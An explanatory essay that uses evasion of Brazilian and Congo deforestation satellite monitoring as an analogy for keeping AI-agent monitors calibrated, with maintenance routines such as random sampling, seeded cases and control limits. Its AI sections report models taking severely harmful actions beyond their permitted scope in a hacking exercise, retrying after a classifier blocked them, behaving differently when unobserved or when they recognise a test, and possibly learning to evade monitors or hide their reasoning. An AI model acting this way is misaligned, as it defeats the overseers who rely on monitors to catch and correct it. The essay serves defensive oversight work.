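### Wet and dry seasons

Reiche and colleagues found much more forest disturbance in the Congo Basin's dry months than in its wet ones. Heavy rain makes many logging roads impassable and clearing harder, so the actual base rate falls in the wet season.

The seasons also change the radar signal from intact forest. Before calculating probabilities, RADD therefore adjusts each new image so that the forest's median signal matches the median expected from the 2017 and 2018 images. This corrects shifts across the whole image but not local ones. Two of the 12 false alarms in the RADD test came from swamp forest, where seasonal flooding can change the signal sharply.

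Rain can delay detection too, because wet soil can make newly cleared land look like forest in radar images. Part of the wet-season drop in alerts may therefore reflect delayed detection rather than less logging. Clouds cause a similar problem for optical systems. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* uses cloud cover as a natural experiment, since clouds that hide clearings from DETER also affect where enforcement officers go.

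Agent work also has busy and quiet periods, such as the weeks before a product release. A developer could copy RADD and align the median score each week, but the median hardly matters if the threshold flags only the top 0.02% of scores. Comparing flag counts with those from the same stage of the previous release cycle is cruder, but it tracks the scores above the threshold.

### Whether Brazil's clearings shrank to escape detection

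DETER, which guides Brazil's inspectors, could originally detect only clearings larger than 25 hectares. *Deforestation Scale and Farm Size* (Assunção, Gandour and colleagues, 2015) reports that clearings below that size made up less than a quarter of the cleared area in 2002 and more than half in the early 2010s.

This could have happened without anyone changing tactics, because total clearing fell from over 27,000 square kilometres in 2004 to about 4,500 in 2012. If small clearings had fallen from 5,000 of 20,000 square kilometres to 2,300 of 4,500, their share would have doubled while their area more than halved.

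Assunção and colleagues used property records to find out who was clearing forest. In the state of Mato Grosso, smallholders' share of the total clearing stayed constant, which fits evasion by large landowners who split their clearings into smaller ones. In Pará, the smallholders' share rose, which suggests that the mix of people clearing forest had changed, as it would if large landowners had stopped and smallholders had carried on.

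The Mato Grosso result has another possible explanation. Smallholders there had also tended to clear more than 25 hectares at a time, so DETER could detect clearing on properties of every size. If enforcement stopped large clearings on all properties while small clearings continued, the shares would also have stayed constant. Climate Policy Initiative's *Strengthening Brazil's Forest Protection* (2015) presents evasion as the researchers' suspicion, and the study's later version, *Property-level assessment of change in forest clearing patterns*, calls the evidence suggestive but not causal.

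The property records were also incomplete. By 2012, less than a quarter of the clearing in each state took place on registered properties, and the researchers think owners inclined to clear forest probably avoided registering. A sharper test would be to check whether clearings cluster just under 25 hectares.

Researchers have had a similar dispute over PRODES, INPE's yearly deforestation map, which leaves out clearings under 6.25 hectares and does not monitor secondary or dry forest. In 2008 the government began using it to identify landowners for fines and to restrict credit in areas with heavy clearing. *Are Brazil's Deforesters Avoiding Detection?* (Richards, Arima and colleagues, 2016) compared PRODES with the University of Maryland's annual map of forest loss. The two maps roughly agreed from 2002 to 2008, showing losses of about 19,000 and 20,000 square kilometres a year. From 2009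 to 2013, PRODES showed about 5,000 a year and the Maryland map about 10,000.

The gap was widest in parts of Mato Grosso and Pará where new farmland was valuable and, the researchers argue, landowners had better technical advice about the monitoring. They estimated that PRODES missed nearly 9,000 square kilometres of deforestation because people had incentives to avoid detection.

Drought may explain some of the gap. The Maryland map includes secondary forest, which probably burns more easily in dry years, and both the map's losses and satellite fire counts jumped in 2010 and 2012. Newer satellite images may also have made the map more sensitive. In *Are Brazil deforesters avoiding detection?*, Bustamante, Valeriano and colleagues (2017) called the analysis biased and not very robust. In *The Rights and Wrongs of Brazil's Forest Monitoring Systems*, Rajão, Moutinho and Soares (2017) objected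 that it ignored Brazil's other systems, including DETER-B, which detects smaller plots. In *Enforcement Evasion Highlights Need for Better Satellite‐Based Forest Governance*, Richards, Cohn and colleagues (2017) maintained that PRODES was capturing a declining share of deforestation.

INPE's *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026) reports accuracy above 94% in every case analysed. But a map can be accurate for the forest it monitors while clearing moves outside that area, so this finding doesn't settle the dispute.

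Mongabay's *Large-scale deforesters emboldened under Brazil's Bolsonaro, data indicate* (2021) reports that the average size of clearings rose again, by 61%, under President Jair Bolsonaro, who abandoned earlier controls. Landowners may have kept clearings small earlier to avoid punishment, but ordinary deterrence would explain the change equally well. The University of Leeds' *Rise of small-scale deforestation across the Amazon* reports that the number of new clearings under one hectare also rose by a third across nine Amazon countries between 2001–2007 and 2008–2014. DETER covers only Brazil, so it may not fully explain this rise, although Brazil has most of the forest and could account for most of the total.

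Some landowners probably did adapt, but none of these studies can show how many.

### New models, new tools and responses to monitoring

A new model can suddenly change the base rate of harmful actions. Anthropic ran several models through a simulated hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and 12% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic designed the exercise to provoke such actions, so the rates are probably far higher than in ordinary work. But if the models differed as much in real use, a monitor's precision would change sharply with each release.

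Giving an agent new tools changes its harmless behaviour. An agent that gains a web browser will log in to sites and download files, which a monitor tuned on coding sessions may mistake for theft. The browser also gives the agent new ways to do harm, which older test cases will not cover.

Agents can respond to a monitor within a single session. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 break-in to see what the model would do if its coding tool's classifier blocked an action. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again, though Anthropic did too little testing to estimate how often it would eventually succeed. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

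Models can also adapt more slowly through training. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to avoid being flagged instead of learning not to misbehave. Anthropic modified a classifier for its training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. It also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because that could teach the model to hide its real reasoning, but it found that a fraction of its training runs had used the written reasoning by accident.

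Richards and colleagues recommend separating forest monitoring from enforcement, so that landowners have less reason to avoid the system that measures clearing. A developer could similarly keep one monitor out of training and use it mainly for measurement.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. A threshold that worked for one model therefore needs retesting on the next, even if the monitor stays the same.

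As models get better at recognising tests, realistic test cases also become harder to produce. In every run of Anthropic's hacking exercise in which the model took a severely harmful action, it believed that the situation was fake in some way. Transcripts from such runs may contain reasoning about simulations, which transcripts of real sabotage would lack. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its misbehaviour will look rarer than it is in real use.

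### When only flagged cases get labels

Developers can retrain and recalibrate a monitor on the cases that reviewers have labelled. If reviewers read only flagged cases, the labelled set includes none of the cases that the monitor missed.

Suppose agents produce 10,000 transcripts a week and overstate their results in 200 of them, half in coding and half in data analysis. The monitor flags 90 of the coding cases, 10 of the data-analysis cases and 100 harmless transcripts. Reviewers read all 200 flags and conclude that 90% of the overstatement happens in coding.

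If the team then treats every unflagged transcript as harmless, its training data will contain 90 data-analysis cases wrongly marked harmless and only 10 marked bad. The retrained monitor will probably catch even fewer bad data-analysis cases. Recalibration has the same problem, because the new curve will give low-scoring data-analysis cases a near-zero probability of being bad. Precision may stay the same or improve, so the team may see no sign of trouble.

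A constant random sample can break this loop. Suppose reviewers also read ten random unflagged transcripts every week. About 1% of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts are bad, so the reviewers have a 74% chance of finding at least one missed case within 13 weeks and can expect to find about five in a year. Nine in ten missed cases are in data analysis. Each sampled transcript represents 980 unflagged ones, and weighting it accordingly raises the estimate for data analysis, on average, from 10 cases a week to the true 100. The team should use the same weights in retraining.

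The sample should not shrink in busy weeks, because the traffic may have changed in those weeks. A year's sample is just 520 transcripts, so it works only for fairly common faults. For rarer ones, the team has to rely on seeded cases and other sources of reports.

### A maintenance routine

The team should rerun the same seeded cases through the whole automated process after every change to the monitor's model, instructions, filters or threshold. Anthropic has updated its filters without checking the effect on recall. Suppose an old version catches 180 of 200 seeds and a new one catches 176. The total has fallen by only four, but the new version may miss 12 cases that the old one caught and catch eight that it missed. If all 12 involve deleted files, the team has found a new blind spot.

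A fixed set gradually becomes outdated, so the team should add new cases as a separate set and keep the old ones for comparison. After the break-ins, Anthropic added three scenarios based on recent incidents to its standard pre-release model tests, and developers could add seeds for monitors in the same way. They should not tune a monitor on the seeds, or its score on them will no longer be a fair test.

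Control limits help a team decide whether a change in the weekly flag count is more than chance. If flags arrive independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For an average of 190 flags, the standard deviation is about 13.8, and limits three standard deviations from the mean are

190 ± 3 × 13.8 ≈ 149 to 231

Chance alone would push the count outside these limits about once in seven years. Each of the four changes in the first table would move the average count outside them. But if the average fell to 145, the count would still land inside the limits in about four weeks out of ten.

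Flags may also arrive in bursts. If they came in groups of four from the same task, the standard deviation would double and the limits would widen to about 107 and 273, so the team would usually miss a fall to 145 a week. Adding up the flags over four weeks would help. The limits for the total would be about 595 and 925, and four weeks at 145 would give 580, which is below the lower limit.

A developer replacing a monitor can run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a week or two, so that changes in traffic can't explain any difference between them. Reviewers need to read only the transcripts that one version flagged and the other didn't. If they find 12 true cases that only the new version flagged and four that only the old one flagged, the new version caught eight more, regardless of how many cases both missed.

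The team should also record the date of each threshold change, the old and new values, the reason, the seed results and the expected effect on the flag count. Without this record, small losses are easy to overlook. Five changes that each lose 3% of the remaining true cases lose 14% of the original cases in total.

Seeds and control limits can detect only the problems they cover. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment by outsiders, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring. A fixed set of seeds might well have missed them.

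### The cost in review hours

Suppose a team reads 50 transcripts a week at 20 minutes each, which takes about 870 hours a year. With the assumptions below, the routine would take 317 hours.

| Task | Work in a year | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading random unflagged transcripts | 10 a week | 173 |
| Writing and checking new seeds | 40, at one hour each | 40 |
| Reading disagreements between versions | 6 changes, 40 transcripts each | 80 |
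| Investigating counts outside the limits | 6, at three hours each | 18 |
| Recording changes | 12, at half an hour each | 6 |

That is more than a third of the team's reading time, which is a lot to take from live flags. The hours need not grow with the size of the team, so they would be less than 4% of reading time for a team ten times as large. A small team should keep the seeds, control limits and records, which take 64 hours in total. It could halve the random sample, but in the earlier example it would then expect to find only two or three missed cases a year.

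Neglecting maintenance can also disrupt work. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the review process, and it flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems.
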